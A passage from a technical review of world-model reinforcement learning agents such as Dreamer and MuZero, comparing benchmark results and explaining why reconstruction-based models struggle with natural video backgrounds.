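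Most of these agents learn each game separately. *Mixture-of-World Models* (2026) reports 110% for a single model shared across games, slightly below the 114% it measured for STORM, an earlier agent with a transformer world model.

An agent can do well on this benchmark without a world model in the usual sense. *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox, November 2026) describes MeanQ-BBF, a model-free agent that averages the value estimates of five large networks. It scored 96%, against 84% for one such network. These are interquartile means, which leave out the top and bottom quarters of the results, so they cannot be compared with the plain means above. The distinction between model-based and model-free agents is also blurry here, because MeanQ-BBF learns to predict latent representations of future states as a training exercise, though it never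 uses those predictions to plan or practise.

### One configuration, more than 150 tasks

The DeepMind Control Suite is a set of simulated robot tasks, each with a maximum score of 1,000. The first Dreamer, learning from images, averaged 823 on 20 of these tasks after 5 million simulator steps, compared with 332 for PlaNet. The model-free agent D4PG averaged 786 after 100 million steps. DreamerV3 later averaged 861 after 1 million steps.

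That was one of eight sets of tasks on which Hafner and colleagues ran DreamerV3, all with the same configuration. The other agents below are all model-free except MuZero and IRIS, which uses a transformer world model.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Simulator steps | DreamerV3 | Rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atari | 57 | 200 million | 830% (median) | MuZero, 693% |
| Atari 100k | 26 | 400,000 | 125% (mean) | IRIS, 105% |
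| DMLab, 3D mazes and puzzles | 30 | 100 million | 71% | IMPALA, 66% after 1 billion steps |
| ProcGen, games with random levels | 16 | 50 million | 66.0 | PPG, 64.9 |
| Control Suite from images | 20 | 1 million | 861 | DrQ-v2, 770 |
| Control Suite from joint readings | 18 | 500,000 | 871 | DMPO, 801 |
| BSuite, small diagnostic tests | 23 | varies | 66% | Bootstrapped DQN, 60% |
| Minecraft diamonds | 1 | 100 million | 9.1 | IMPALA, 7.1 |

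On DMLab, DreamerV3 outperformed the agents it was compared with while using a tenth of the data. Its advantage on ProcGen was small and based on a single training run per game. On Atari 100k, its median score was only 49%, slightly below the 51% of another world-model agent.

In the Minecraft diamond task, an agent gets one point for each of 12 items on the way to a diamond, starting with a log. Each episode takes place in a new random world, and experienced human players need about 20 minutes. DreamerV3 was the first agent to find diamonds with no human data and no hand-designed sequence of easier tasks. It found at least one in each of its ten training runs, but at the end of training it got a diamond in only 0.4% of episodes. The setup also made the task easier by giving the agent inventory counts and its health along with a 64 × 64 image, and by letting it craft items with single commands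 instead of dragging them around a menu.

Hafner and colleagues used the same settings for every task, but trained a new network from scratch each time. The DreamerV3 model that plays Pong was not trained on Breakout, so these are still instance-level models in the sense used here, except on benchmarks such as ProcGen and Minecraft, where the scene varies. The paper leaves a single world model for all domains to future work. Hansen, Su and Wang went further in this direction by training one TD-MPC2 agent on 80 control tasks, though again without images.

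### Dreamer 4 learns Minecraft from recordings

DreamerV3 needed about 1,400 hours of its own play to learn Minecraft. A robot that practises this way can break things, so *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) tests whether an agent can find a diamond in the game after learning only from recordings. The agent, Dreamer 4, learned from 2,541 hours of video of paid players, along with their mouse and keyboard actions.

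Dreamer 4 replaces the RSSM with a much larger model of two billion parameters. An encoder and decoder first learn to reconstruct frames in which up to 90% of the patches are missing. A transformer then predicts the latent code of the next frame by removing noise, as in diffusion. Diffusion models typically need 64 or more passes through the network to produce good images, but this one learns to take bigger steps and needs four. Murphy points out that it is still slower to sample from than the earlier Dreamer models.

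After this, the agent learns to imitate the players and to predict rewards. It then improves its policy on imagined rollouts, with a penalty for straying too far from the policy it learned by imitation.

Hafner and colleagues ran 1,000 test episodes of an hour each. This table gives the share in which each agent got the item:

| Agent | Stone pickaxe | Iron pickaxe | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| VPT, imitation from 270,000 hours of web video | 0% | 0% | 0% |
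| Gemma 3, a vision-language model, tuned on the recordings | 76.7% | 11.2% | 0% |
| Dreamer 4, imitation only | 89.4% | 16.9% | 0% |
| Dreamer 4, with imagined practice | 90.1% | 29.0% | 0.7% |

The imagined practice therefore helped most with the later, harder items. The agent still collected only seven diamonds in 1,000 episodes, and it followed a fixed list of prompts (mine logs, craft planks, and so on) instead of working out the overall plan itself. Its 0.7% rate is not directly comparable with DreamerV3's 0.4%, because Dreamer 4 had longer episodes, had no inventory readout, and had to use the ordinary crafting menus.

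In a separate test of Dreamer 4's world model, a person tried to complete 16 tasks by playing inside it. They succeeded at 14, compared with five in the best earlier Minecraft model. Dreamer 4's model has a memory of only 9.6 seconds, and items in the inventory sometimes change for no reason.

The most important result for real video probably concerns missing action labels. Most videos on the web come with no record of the keystrokes or motor commands behind them. Hafner and colleagues trained the model on all the Minecraft video but supplied the actions for only 100 hours of it. Its predictions came closer to the true video than those of a model with no action labels, and this gain was 85% of the gain from a full set of labels on one measure of image accuracy and 100% on another. Labels from Minecraft's ordinary landscape also gave 76% and 80% of the gain in its underworld, which looks very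 different, though the model still needed to see unlabelled video of the underworld.

Hafner and colleagues also trained the world model on camera footage. In a model trained on 180 hours of robot video, a person could steer the imagined arm to pick up objects, flip a bowl or move a towel. Another was trained on 100 hours of video of people working in 45 kitchens and tested on clips from the same kitchens. The generated videos look good and are evidence that the algorithm can learn to predict real scenes. But nobody trained a policy in these models or ran one on a robot, so whether an agent could learn to act from those predictions is untested.

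### Does predicting the image help?

MuZero does not predict images and Dreamer relies on predicting them, but they differ in too many other ways for their scores to show which choice is better. In *Models, Pixels, and Rewards*, Babaeizadeh and colleagues compared the two choices more directly on seven Control Suite tasks. One model predicted only rewards. The other four also predicted images, and differed in whether they computed the dynamics and the reward from latent states or from predicted frames. All five used the same planner, the cross-entropy method.

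The reward-only model did worst overall when each agent collected its own data. Poor exploration alone could explain that, so Babaeizadeh and colleagues pooled the agents' data and trained all five models on it. The reward-only model then scored 217 on the running cheetah, while PlaNet's design scored 502. On two tasks, catching a ball in a cup and reaching for a target, every model scored above 900, so part of the original gap on those tasks came from exploration.

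More image prediction generally meant better control. When Babaeizadeh and colleagues gave the PlaNet-style model the whole frame but had it reconstruct only the centre, its scores fell as the target area shrank. Predicting images did not guarantee success, however. On several tasks, the model that computed its dynamics in latent space but predicted the reward from the predicted frame was hardly better than the reward-only model.

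They also shrank the image-predicting models to make them less accurate. On the cheetah task, image error and final score had a correlation of −0.96 for one design and −0.92 for another, so agents with more accurate image predictions nearly always scored higher. Reward error had no consistent relationship with score. One possible reason is that a model can fit the rewards it has seen so closely that the planner keeps returning to familiar situations.

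This is good evidence for image prediction on these tasks, but it doesn't refute MuZero, because the reward-only model learned no value function or policy, which supply much of MuZero's training signal. Babaeizadeh and colleagues also left open whether the finding holds for more complicated images. In these simulations, almost nothing moves except the robot and the object it handles, so a model that predicts the pixels accurately also predicts most of what matters for the task.

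### What the benchmark images have in common

The images in these benchmarks are simpler than they may look. The programs that draw them are often tiny. An Atari cartridge, for example, typically held a few kilobytes. Minecraft is a much bigger program, but it builds its landscapes from one-metre blocks with a limited set of textures.

The camera is also simple. It stays still in many Atari games and Control Suite tasks, and otherwise follows the player or robot by a fixed rule. In Minecraft it turns by exactly the amount the player commands. Backgrounds are mostly plain or repetitive, with flat colours in Atari and a patterned floor in the Control Suite. An agent can solve some simulated tasks without looking at the image.

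Training and testing also use the same simulator. The new levels in ProcGen, new worlds in Minecraft and new tracks in CarRacing come from the same programs that generated the training ones. Even Dreamer 4, which learned from recordings of other players, was tested in the game they had played.

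## Why should camera footage be harder to learn from than game frames?

The simplest answer is that the physical world is more complicated than a game. *Natural Environment Benchmarks for Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Wu and Pineau, 2018) supports this by comparing amounts of data. The core of MuJoCo, the physics engine behind the Control Suite, takes up only about a megabyte, whereas a robot's stereo camera produces over ten megabytes every second. This is weak evidence, because a camera pointed at a blank wall produces just as many bytes. The comparison also doesn't show which parts of the footage make learning harder.

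### Background pixels outnumber the ones that matter

The reconstruction loss gives a more specific reason. In PlaNet's loss, an error in any of an image's 12,288 colour values costs half its square in nats. A ball four pixels wide and four pixels high covers 48 of those values. If the decoder draws the ball in the wrong place, it gets 96 values wrong: 48 where the ball should be and 48 where it shouldn't. With an error of 0.5 in each, the penalty is:

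96 × 0.5² / 2 = 12 nats

Now suppose the background is moving, and the decoder is off by 0.1 on each of the other 12,192 values:

12,192 × 0.1² / 2 ≈ 61 nats

Halving the squared error on the background lowers the loss by about 30 nats, while placing the ball perfectly lowers it by 12. Omitting the ball adds only 6 nats, because then only 48 values are wrong.

When a game shows a ball moving over a still background, the decoder can learn the background once and store it in its weights. The latent state then doesn't have to encode the background, and the ball soon accounts for one of the largest remaining reconstruction errors. If the background keeps changing, as it often does in camera footage, the latent state has to encode it too, which leaves less room for the ball.

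The example shows which improvement training favours, but the model won't necessarily lose the ball, since a large enough latent state can hold both. Lowering the decoder's variance doesn't change which penalty is larger, because it multiplies both by the same factor. In *Make the Pertinent Salient*, Kim, Lanier and colleagues (2024) similarly argue that Dreamer's reconstruction works well if the image mostly shows what the task requires, but otherwise wastes capacity and makes the dynamics harder to learn.

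The KL term conflicts with reconstruction because it limits the information the latent state takes from each new image. In *MInCo*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that this conflict does little harm when the background is simple and still, but hurts performance when the background moves.

All of this assumes that the relevant part of the image accounts for little of its variation. Balestriero and LeCun (2024) tested this on photographs in *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception*. They split the images of Tiny ImageNet, a set of small labelled photos, into components ordered by how much of the pixel variance each explains. A classifier given only the top components, which explain 90% of the variance, reached 45% accuracy. Accuracy was 55% with only the bottom components, which explain 20% of the variance and overlap slightly with the top set. They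 also measured how well the best features for reconstruction work for classification. The two goals agreed closely for images without backgrounds, even with a small latent state, but less closely with backgrounds, higher resolution and finer distinctions between classes.

That supports the pixel-count argument fairly well, though classifying still photos is a different problem from control. The top components of a photo tend to be broad patches of light and dark. Those patches may be what a robot needs to find the edge of a table, whereas the fine texture that distinguishes two breeds of dog is useless for that task.

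More data might not solve the problem, as Van Assel, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) proved for linear models in *Joint-Embedding vs Reconstruction*. In their setting, each image contains k relevant features plus random irrelevant ones. In the simplest case, an encoder and decoder with room for k features keep the k that vary most. However many images there are, they leave out the irrelevant features only if each varies less than the relevant feature that varies least. A model trained on labels, by contrast, learns to ignore irrelevant features once it has enough examples.

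One remedy is to alter the training images at random in ways that imitate the irrelevant variation. Van Assel and colleagues compared reconstruction with *joint embedding*, which has no decoder and trains the encoder to give two altered copies of an image similar representations. Joint embedding needs less closely matched alterations than reconstruction when the irrelevant features are strong, but more closely matched ones when they are weak. This fits LeCun's argument for predicting features instead of pixels. In a test of deep networks on corrupted photos, accuracy fell between the mildest and the most severe corruption by an average of 25% for a network trained by reconstruction, and by 11% and 12% for two trained by joint embedding.

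The theorem applies only loosely to Dreamer, which learns from sequences and receives the actions as input. Dreamer also predicts reward, which acts as a kind of label, though it is only one number per frame.

### Blurred futures and accumulated errors

Squared error causes a separate problem when the future is uncertain. Suppose a ball is equally likely to bounce left or right, and one pixel will be white (1) if it goes left and black (0) if it goes right. A prediction of 1 is right half the time and off by 1 the other half, so its average squared error is 0.5. A prediction of 0.5 always has a squared error of 0.25. Predicting a grey smear in both places therefore gives a lower average error than predicting a sharp ball in either.

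Mathieu, Couprie and LeCun (2015), in *Deep multi-scale video prediction beyond mean square error*, described this effect and measured it on camera footage. They trained a network on sports videos to predict the next frame from the previous four, then scored it on the moving parts of 378 clips of people, using a measure of image accuracy in decibels where higher is better. Trained with squared error, the network scored 27.6 on the next frame and 22.5 on the one after, while repeating the last frame scored 28.6 and 26.3. Adding a penalty for missing edges and a second network that tried to tell predicted frames from real ones raised the scores to 31.5 and 28.0, above those of the repeated frame.

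Blurry predictions come mostly from a loss that favors averaging the possible futures, so they are avoidable. A diffusion model such as DIAMOND's generates one possible future instead. PlaNet can do the same if its stochastic state records which future occurred. Games also have uncertain futures, but every leaf and passer-by in a street scene adds more possibilities, and a small latent state cannot record them all.

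Errors also build up over an imagined rollout, because each prediction becomes the input to the next. Let eₕ be the error after h steps, ε the new error added at each step, and L the factor by which one step magnifies the error already present. Starting from no error:

eₕ = L·eₕ₋₁ + ε = ε(1 − Lʰ) / (1 − L)

(For L = 1, the error is simply hε.) With ε = 0.01, the outcome depends heavily on L:

| L | Error after 15 steps | Error after 50 steps |
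|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| 1.0 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| 1.1 | 0.32 | 11.6 |

*TriTD* (2026), a paper on faster video generation, derives an upper bound of this kind for video models that generate one chunk at a time. Errors in early chunks count for more because they pass through more later steps.

Errors don't always grow this way. Lambert, Pister and Calandra (2022), in *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models*, trained networks to predict simple systems whose stability they could set. The error soon levelled off in stable systems but grew too fast to plot in unstable ones. They concluded that error growth depends most on the system's own dynamics and less on the design of the model.

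Those models received short lists of numbers, such as positions and velocities, rather than images. A balancing pole is hard to predict for long whether a program draws it or a camera films it. Camera footage can still make prediction harder by increasing the error added at each step. When a model takes its own generated frames as input, those frames also look less and less like the ones it trained on. According to *Mitigating Compounding Error via Video Representation Regularization* (2026), the output of video diffusion models still deteriorates quickly after tens of generation steps. Dreamer's short imagined rollouts largely avoid the problem.

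### A more accurate model can lead to worse actions

Even a lower prediction error doesn't guarantee better behaviour from the agent. Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) named this problem in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*. The model is trained to give the recorded data a high likelihood, but the agent uses it to obtain reward.

Researchers trained 1,000 models of the cart and pole and 2,400 of the running cheetah, and compared each model's likelihood with the reward its planner earned. When they measured likelihood on expert data, planners using models with higher likelihood tended to earn more reward. When they measured it on data covering the whole range of states, they found no clear relationship.

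They then searched for small changes to a cart-and-pole model, which had earned a reward of 176, that would lower the reward without lowering the likelihood. Changing only the last layer, about 1% of the parameters, cut the reward to 98 while the likelihood rose slightly. The plan made with the altered model was nearly the same except at one moment. This shows that a more accurate model can lead to worse control, although ordinary training may rarely produce such an extreme case.

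These models also worked from positions and velocities. With images, however, Babaeizadeh and colleagues found that accuracy and score rose together on the cheetah task, where almost nothing moves except the robot. The two findings are compatible if the location of the errors is what matters. In video of a robot in a busy workshop, a model could greatly lower its image error by predicting the traffic outside the window, without predicting the robot any better. This is an inference, since neither experiment used natural video. The survey *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) describes weak links between accuracy and action quality as common in the field.

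### Backgrounds that move on their own

A *distractor* is anything in the image that changes but doesn't matter to the task. Theorists usually study distractors that are also *exogenous*, which means that the agent's actions don't influence them. *Provable RL with Exogenous Distractors via Multistep Inverse Dynamics* (2021) gave a formal version, the exogenous block Markov decision process. It splits the state into a part s that the agent can affect and a part ξ that it can't:

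P(s′, ξ′ | s, ξ, a) = T(s′ | s, a) · T_ξ(ξ′ | ξ)

The next state s depends only on the current s and the action, and the next value of the exogenous part ξ depends only on the current ξ. The image x depends on both s and ξ, but the reward depends only on s and the action. If the task is to walk along a path, s might be the walker's position and ξ the positions of geese on the grass. The geese are exogenous only as long as they don't react to the walker or block the path.

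Unlike camera grain, geese are correlated in time. A goose's position helps predict where the goose will be a moment later, so a predictive model can lower its error by storing that position. Storing the grain wouldn't lower the error, because grain in one frame doesn't help predict grain in the next.

In *Towards Principled Representation Learning from Videos for Reinforcement Learning*, Misra, Saran and colleagues (2024) examined how much an agent can learn from video that has no record of the actions. An encoder first learns from the video, then stays frozen while the agent learns a task with it. Their positive result covers video with no exogenous noise, although frame-by-frame noise is allowed. One method it covers is *forward modelling*, where the encoder's output has to predict a frame several steps later. It needs three main assumptions:

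- The videos show every reachable state often enough, and the people in them don't choose their actions according to the noise.
- The networks are flexible enough to represent the best possible predictor.
- Any two different states lead to measurably different futures in the videos.

With S states, videos of H steps and n videos, the probability that the encoder misidentifies a state is then, with confidence 1 − δ, at most:

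(4S³H² / η²β) · √( ln(|F||Φ|/δ) / n )

Here η is the probability that the rarest reachable state appears, β measures how different the futures of any two states are, and |F| and |Φ| are the numbers of predictors and encoders that training can choose from. The error bound goes to zero as n grows, and the number of practice episodes the agent needs afterwards doesn't depend on how complex the encoder is.

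In this setting, video alone is enough in principle, but the formula is not a useful guide to how much video to collect. For 100 states, videos of ten steps, η = 0.01 and β = 0.5, bringing the bound down to 1% takes more than 10²⁹ videos, while Misra and colleagues' networks learned from far fewer.

The negative result is that exogenous noise can make video without actions useless for this purpose. If the encoder sorts images into at most 2^(1/(4ε) − 1) categories, there is an environment in which the agent's final policy falls short of the best one by more than ε, regardless of how much video and practice it gets. For ε = 0.01, this applies to any encoder with up to 2²⁴ (about 17 million) categories. Yet an agent that learns with access to its actions can solve the same environment efficiently.

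Misra and colleagues illustrate the reason with a grid of identical mazes, one controlled by the agent and the rest by other players. The video alone doesn't show which maze is the agent's, so the encoder has to record all of them. If each maze has ten possible positions, one maze needs ten categories, but a three-by-three grid needs 10⁹. An encoder that is also given the agent's actions can find the maze that responds to them and ignore the others.

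This theorem applies to encoders trained on web video and then frozen, and even there it describes a worst case. Misra and colleagues suggest that learning may still work when the agent's own state predicts the next image better than anything else does, as in many 3D games. The theorem doesn't apply to Dreamer, because Dreamer records its actions and continues to train its encoder, so it doesn't show that Dreamer should fail on camera footage. It also doesn't apply to Dreamer 4, which had action labels for 100 hours of its video.

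Their experiments showed the same pattern on a small scale. They drew ten coloured diamonds over images from a grid maze and two Doom scenarios, with each diamond following a fixed path. In the maze, forward modelling still worked but did much worse, and worse still when the diamonds were larger or more numerous. When the diamonds instead jumped to random places in every frame, performance fell only slightly. The cause was therefore the diamonds' correlation over time, at least for this method.

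The same experiments also tested a *contrastive objective*, which trains a model to tell the true future frame from wrong ones. The positive theorem also covers a version of this method, but the method failed completely when the moving diamonds were present. The diamonds alone probably revealed whether two frames belonged together, so the encoder could ignore the player. Removing the decoder is therefore not enough by itself, because a model can also use irrelevant detail to meet a different objective. An encoder trained to predict the action taken between two frames did best throughout.

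### Modelling only what affects reward

If irrelevant detail is the problem, a model could try to predict only what affects reward. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, made the formal case for this. Planning methods repeatedly apply the *Bellman update*, which estimates the value of a state from the next reward and the value v of the next state:

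𝒯v(s) = E[ r + γv(s′) ]

The average is over the policy's actions and the model's predicted next states. Two models are *value equivalent* for a given set of policies and a given set of functions v if they produce the same update for every pairing of a policy and a function from those sets. A planner that uses only those policies and functions will get the same result with either model.

Suppose a door leads with equal probability to a red room or a blue room, each worth 4. A model in which the door always leads to the red room is wrong about the world but gives the correct value. If a new task makes the blue room worth 6, the correct average is 5, but the model still gives 4. Grimm and colleagues proved that adding a policy or function to the sets can only rule models out, and that only the true model remains once the sets include every possible policy and function.

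They also proved that training for likelihood can miss a value-equivalent model even when the network could represent one. In three small tasks, models trained for value equivalence led to better policies than models trained for likelihood, especially when the models were small. The model in the pixel-count example is also too small to represent everything. The value equivalence principle describes MuZero's training signals well. A follow-up paper, *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021), repeats that value-equivalent models can ignore aspects of the environment unrelated to the task.

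Learning a model from reward and value alone works poorly when reward is rare. If a robot is rewarded only for lifting a cup and hasn't yet managed it, every reward in its data is zero. Its value estimates are zero too, so the Bellman update gives 0 + γ × 0 = 0 whatever the model predicts. All models are then value equivalent, including one that leaves out the cup. Reconstructing the image would at least give the encoder some training signal for representing the cup. Even when there are rewards, Kim and colleagues note that they provide a limited and noisy signal for learning what an image contains. DreamerV2's poor scores without its image loss are consistent with this.

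Value equivalence theory also assumes the agent already knows the state. Grimm and colleagues left open whether the value equivalence loss could teach an encoder to extract that state from images. The theory therefore shows that a model can safely ignore irrelevant details in the footage, but not how an agent that receives little reward can learn to ignore them.

### Trouble in the image and trouble in the world

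Some of these difficulties concern only the picture. Natural textures vary more than the flat colours of a game, so the decoder has more to reconstruct. If a cloud moves away from the sun and every colour value rises by 0.1, missing the change adds about 61 nats to the decoder's reconstruction loss, although no object in view has moved. Camera motion changes nearly every pixel at once. When the camera is mounted on the robot's own arm, the robot's actions cause that motion, so it isn't exogenous. A better encoder or training objective could in principle overcome all of these difficulties.

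Even a perfect encoder would leave other difficulties. Camera images don't show how much water is in a closed bottle, so two identical images can lead to different results when the robot lifts it. Zhang and colleagues attribute part of the real world's apparent randomness to such unobserved variables. Motors also introduce delay, so the current frame may show the effect of a command from several steps ago. A recurrent network can learn to allow for a constant delay, but a varying one adds uncertainty. The exogenous-noise theorems don't cover these problems because they assume that a single image is enough to identify the state.

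Contact is hard to predict because a tiny difference in position can change the outcome. A gripper that moves a millimetre too far can knock over a cup it would otherwise have left standing. If a 64-pixel-wide image covers 64 centimetres of table, that millimetre is a tenth of a pixel. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* gives hidden state, branching futures and sudden changes in dynamics as reasons long rollouts are brittle in such settings, and concludes that no current remedy eliminates the problem.

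Simulators can include these physical difficulties too. MuJoCo models contact, and Dreamer controls simulated robots that walk and hop. But a simulator follows the same simplified rules every time, so a model can learn them from experience. Camera footage of a real robot usually combines visual and physical difficulties, which makes a failure hard to diagnose. Composited video changes only the scenery, so any drop in an agent's performance there must come from the image.

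## What happens when real video is placed behind a simulated task?

Researchers have trained agents on composited video since at least 2018, and the agents usually do worse than on plain backgrounds, often much worse. But many of the agents that do worse have no world model.

### Driving clips behind Atari games

Zhang and colleagues replaced the black pixels in 16 Atari games, mostly ones with black backgrounds, with driving clips from Kinetics, a large collection of short videos. The frames played in order, so the traffic moved normally. They then shrank the combined image to 84 × 84 greyscale pixels and trained four algorithms (PPO, ACKTR, A2C and DQN) on it from scratch. They used the same 840 clips for training and testing, so the experiment tested the algorithms, not whether learned weights carry over to new scenes.

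In some games the agents failed completely, while in others their scores dropped only a little. To find out whether any changing background would have the same effect, Zhang and colleagues also filled the black areas of four games with random noise, redrawn for every frame. Scores were highest with the black background and lowest with video. In Amidar, ACKTR and PPO did nearly as well with noise as with black, but far worse with video. In Beamrider, no algorithm learned a good policy with noise or video.

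All four algorithms are model-free, so neither the reconstruction loss nor errors in imagined rollouts can explain the drop. Agents that learn from images therefore share part of the trouble with natural video, with or without a model. One possible reason is that a passing car looks more like a game object than noise does, though the experiment didn't test this. The size of the drop is uncertain because two public implementations of the same algorithms gave quite different scores.

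Zhang and colleagues also put the same clips in place of the floor in four simulated-robot tasks in MuJoCo, and the scores hardly changed. PPO and A2C learned policies just as good even when pure noise replaced the whole image, because they had found a pattern of movement that works without looking, which engineers call *open-loop control*. An unchanged score when the background changes is therefore no evidence about an agent's vision, including its ability to ignore the video, unless a blind agent would have scored lower.

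### Three disturbances at once

Stone, Ramirez and colleagues (2021), in *The Distracting Control Suite*, built what became a common test of this kind. It takes six tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite and adds three disturbances, separately or together:

- The background shows clips from DAVIS, a collection of short natural videos. Each clip plays to its end and then backwards, so there are no cuts. The floor becomes partly or fully transparent in most tasks so that the video is visible.
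- The colours of all the objects drift at random.
- The camera wanders around the scene, moves closer or further away, and tilts.

Each disturbance can change during an episode or only between episodes. Stone and colleagues trained two model-free algorithms, SAC and QT-Opt, with the disturbances present. The best versions used randomly cropped training images, a technique called RAD. The table shows the share of its undisturbed score that each agent kept when the disturbances changed during the episode. The easy setting has four background videos, and the medium setting has eight, with larger changes of colour and camera.

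| Agent and setting | Background only | Colour only | Camera only | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC with cropping, easy | 75% | 80% | 72% | 32% |
| QT-Opt with cropping, easy | 87% | 97% | 80% | 42% |
| SAC with cropping, medium | 81% | 71% | 45% | 11% |
| QT-Opt with cropping, medium | 83% | 91% | 52% | 13% |

The disturbances did more harm together than their separate effects would predict. If they had acted independently, QT-Opt would have kept 0.87 × 0.97 × 0.80, or 68%, of its performance in the easy setting, but it kept 42%. In the medium setting, the agents barely beat one that couldn't see the task because Stone and colleagues had turned its camera away.

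Background video alone lowered these agents' scores fairly modestly, while the moving camera lowered them much more in the medium setting. Later papers often cite a low score on the full benchmark as evidence about natural video, but much of the drop may come from the camera.

Motion wasn't the main difficulty for these agents either. In the easy setting, QT-Opt kept 87% of its score when the background video played, but 60% when the background was a still frame that changed only between episodes. Stone and colleagues suggest that a playing video helps the agent learn to ignore backgrounds by showing it more of them during training.

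### PlaNet and Dreamer with video backgrounds

Stone and colleagues tested no world models on their suite. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Simplified Temporal Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, ran PlaNet on it with only the background disturbance, using four DAVIS videos and five training runs per task. PlaNet failed, though the implementation was probably sound, because it outperformed the original PlaNet results on plain backgrounds. Zhao and colleagues attribute the failure to the reconstruction loss.

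Their own model did much better. It has no decoder and learns by predicting the next latent state and the reward. It also differs from PlaNet in that it trains on randomly cropped images and uses an extra network to infer the agent's action from two successive latent states. Removing the decoder was not enough, since a version of PlaNet with a contrastive objective in place of reconstruction also did far worse than their model.

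PlaNet failed, while QT-Opt kept 87% on a similar background of four videos. This suggests that a reconstructing world model has an additional weakness, but QT-Opt also had the benefit of cropping, which PlaNet lacked, and that may explain part of the difference.

Li ran a better-controlled comparison of three agents that shared the same RSSM, actor and critic, and differed only in how the world model learned from images. The first, the original Dreamer, reconstructed the images. The second applied a contrastive objective to patches of future images. The third predicted a representation of the future image without using negative examples. Li trained each agent for a million steps on three Control Suite tasks (the spinning finger, the running cheetah and the walking robot), with three runs per task.

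On plain backgrounds, all three agents reached similar scores. Li then added coloured balls bouncing behind the robot. Dreamer levelled off well below the contrastive agent on the cheetah task, though not on every task, while the third agent stayed near its starting score throughout. With colour clips from Kinetics as the background, the contrastive agent learned well, but Dreamer made little progress on any task and the third agent did no better.

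This is good evidence that the reconstruction objective fails on these backgrounds, rather than the RSSM or the way Dreamer trains its policy. It is weaker evidence for any particular replacement. The third agent had no decoder either, and Misra and colleagues' contrastive encoder failed completely when diamonds drifted across a maze. Li also describes the experiments as small and built on an older architecture.

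### Does DreamerV3 do better?

DreamerV3 is a stronger agent than the one Li tested, but it also does poorly on the Distracting Control Suite. In *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation*, Freed, Singh and colleagues (2026) trained a 12-million-parameter DreamerV3 for 500,000 steps with all three disturbances. It averaged 277 over the six tasks, compared with 861 on 20 undisturbed tasks after twice as much experience. They also list 270 for SAC with cropping and 343 for QT-Opt with cropping, so DreamerV3 was about as good as model-free agents from several years earlier.

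Scores varied widely around the average. DreamerV3 scored 547 on the walking robot but only 33 on the spinning finger, where SAC with cropping scored 338. Freed and colleagues also tested on background videos that the agent had not trained on, so some of the shortfall may come from a failure to generalize to new scenes rather than to learn.

Their own agent, VIBES, averaged 701. Its latent state has to predict the reward and the next latent state instead of reconstructing the image. When Freed and colleagues put reconstruction back and left the rest of the architecture alone, the average fell to 417. That supports Li's conclusion, but the reconstructing version still beat DreamerV3 by 140 points, so the objective can't account for the whole gap between VIBES and DreamerV3. Reconstruction also made almost no difference on the cheetah task and raised the score on the walking robot from 574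 to 639. Freed and colleagues say they don't know when reconstruction remains competitive.

A second experiment in the same paper complicates the claim that DreamerV3 can't cope with real scenery. A simulated robot arm had to lift a cube or turn a tap in front of real indoor scenes. Each episode used one of 88 scenes, chosen at random, as a still background.

| Agent | Learned parameters | Lift cube | Turn tap |
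|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3, small | 0.7 million | 435 | 105 |
| DreamerV3, larger | 10.5 million | 607 | 851 |
| VIBES | 3.3 million | 562 | 757 |

The larger DreamerV3 showed no statistically significant difference from VIBES on either task, while the small one hardly learned to turn the tap. Freed and colleagues then looked at which images the larger DreamerV3 represented most similarly. About 41% of a frame's closest matches from other episodes had the same background, compared with 6% to 8% for VIBES and about 1% expected from an encoder that ignored the background. The larger DreamerV3 had kept the background in its latent state, but it had enough capacity to represent the cube and the tap as well.

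This fits the pixel-count argument. It also suggests that motion is a bigger problem for DreamerV3 than for Stone and colleagues' model-free agents, which performed better with videos playing in the background than with still frames. However, the two experiments used different tasks, and nobody has run DreamerV3 on the indoor scenes with people walking through them.

### A background the model can learn perfectly

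Hutson, Kauvar and Haber designed a background to exploit this weakness in *Policy-shaped prediction* (2024). It consists of 2,500 still pictures, not camera footage, and each picture is a 16 × 16 grid of randomly coloured squares. Only the time elapsed in the episode (625 values) and part of the agent's last action (four values) determine which picture appears. The background is therefore intricate and fully predictable, but useless for the task. Hutson and colleagues compare it to a person's own shadow, which moves whenever the person does.

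Hutson and colleagues also tested the agents on plain backgrounds and on greyscale driving clips from Kinetics. The two tasks were making a cheetah run and making a one-legged robot, the hopper, stand up. DreamerPro is a version of Dreamer with no decoder, DrQ-v2 is model-free, and PSP (policy-shaped prediction) is their own modification of DreamerV3. Each score is the mean of three runs.

| Agent | Cheetah: plain | Cheetah: video | Cheetah: grids | Hopper: plain | Hopper: video | Hopper: grids |
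|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 521 | 244 | 158 | 867 | 174 | 5 |
| DreamerPro | 908 | 179 | 40 | 890 | 562 | 4 |
| DrQ-v2 | 736 | 364 | 565 | 753 | 781 | 210 |
| PSP | 712 | 409 | 383 | 866 | 418 | 129 |

DreamerV3 and DreamerPro both failed on the grids. DreamerV3's decoder reproduced the coloured squares almost perfectly but blurred the cheetah or drew background in its place. To check that the cause was the grids' predictability and not their appearance, Hutson and colleagues showed the same pictures in random order, and DreamerV3 then learned the task well. This matches Misra and colleagues' result with the moving diamonds.

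On the cheetah task, DrQ-v2, which is model-free, scored higher with the grids than with the driving video, while DreamerV3, which uses a world model, scored lower. A background that a model can learn to predict seems to be especially harmful to world models. The hopper scores vary too much to add much evidence, and only one of PSP's three runs on the grids learned the task.

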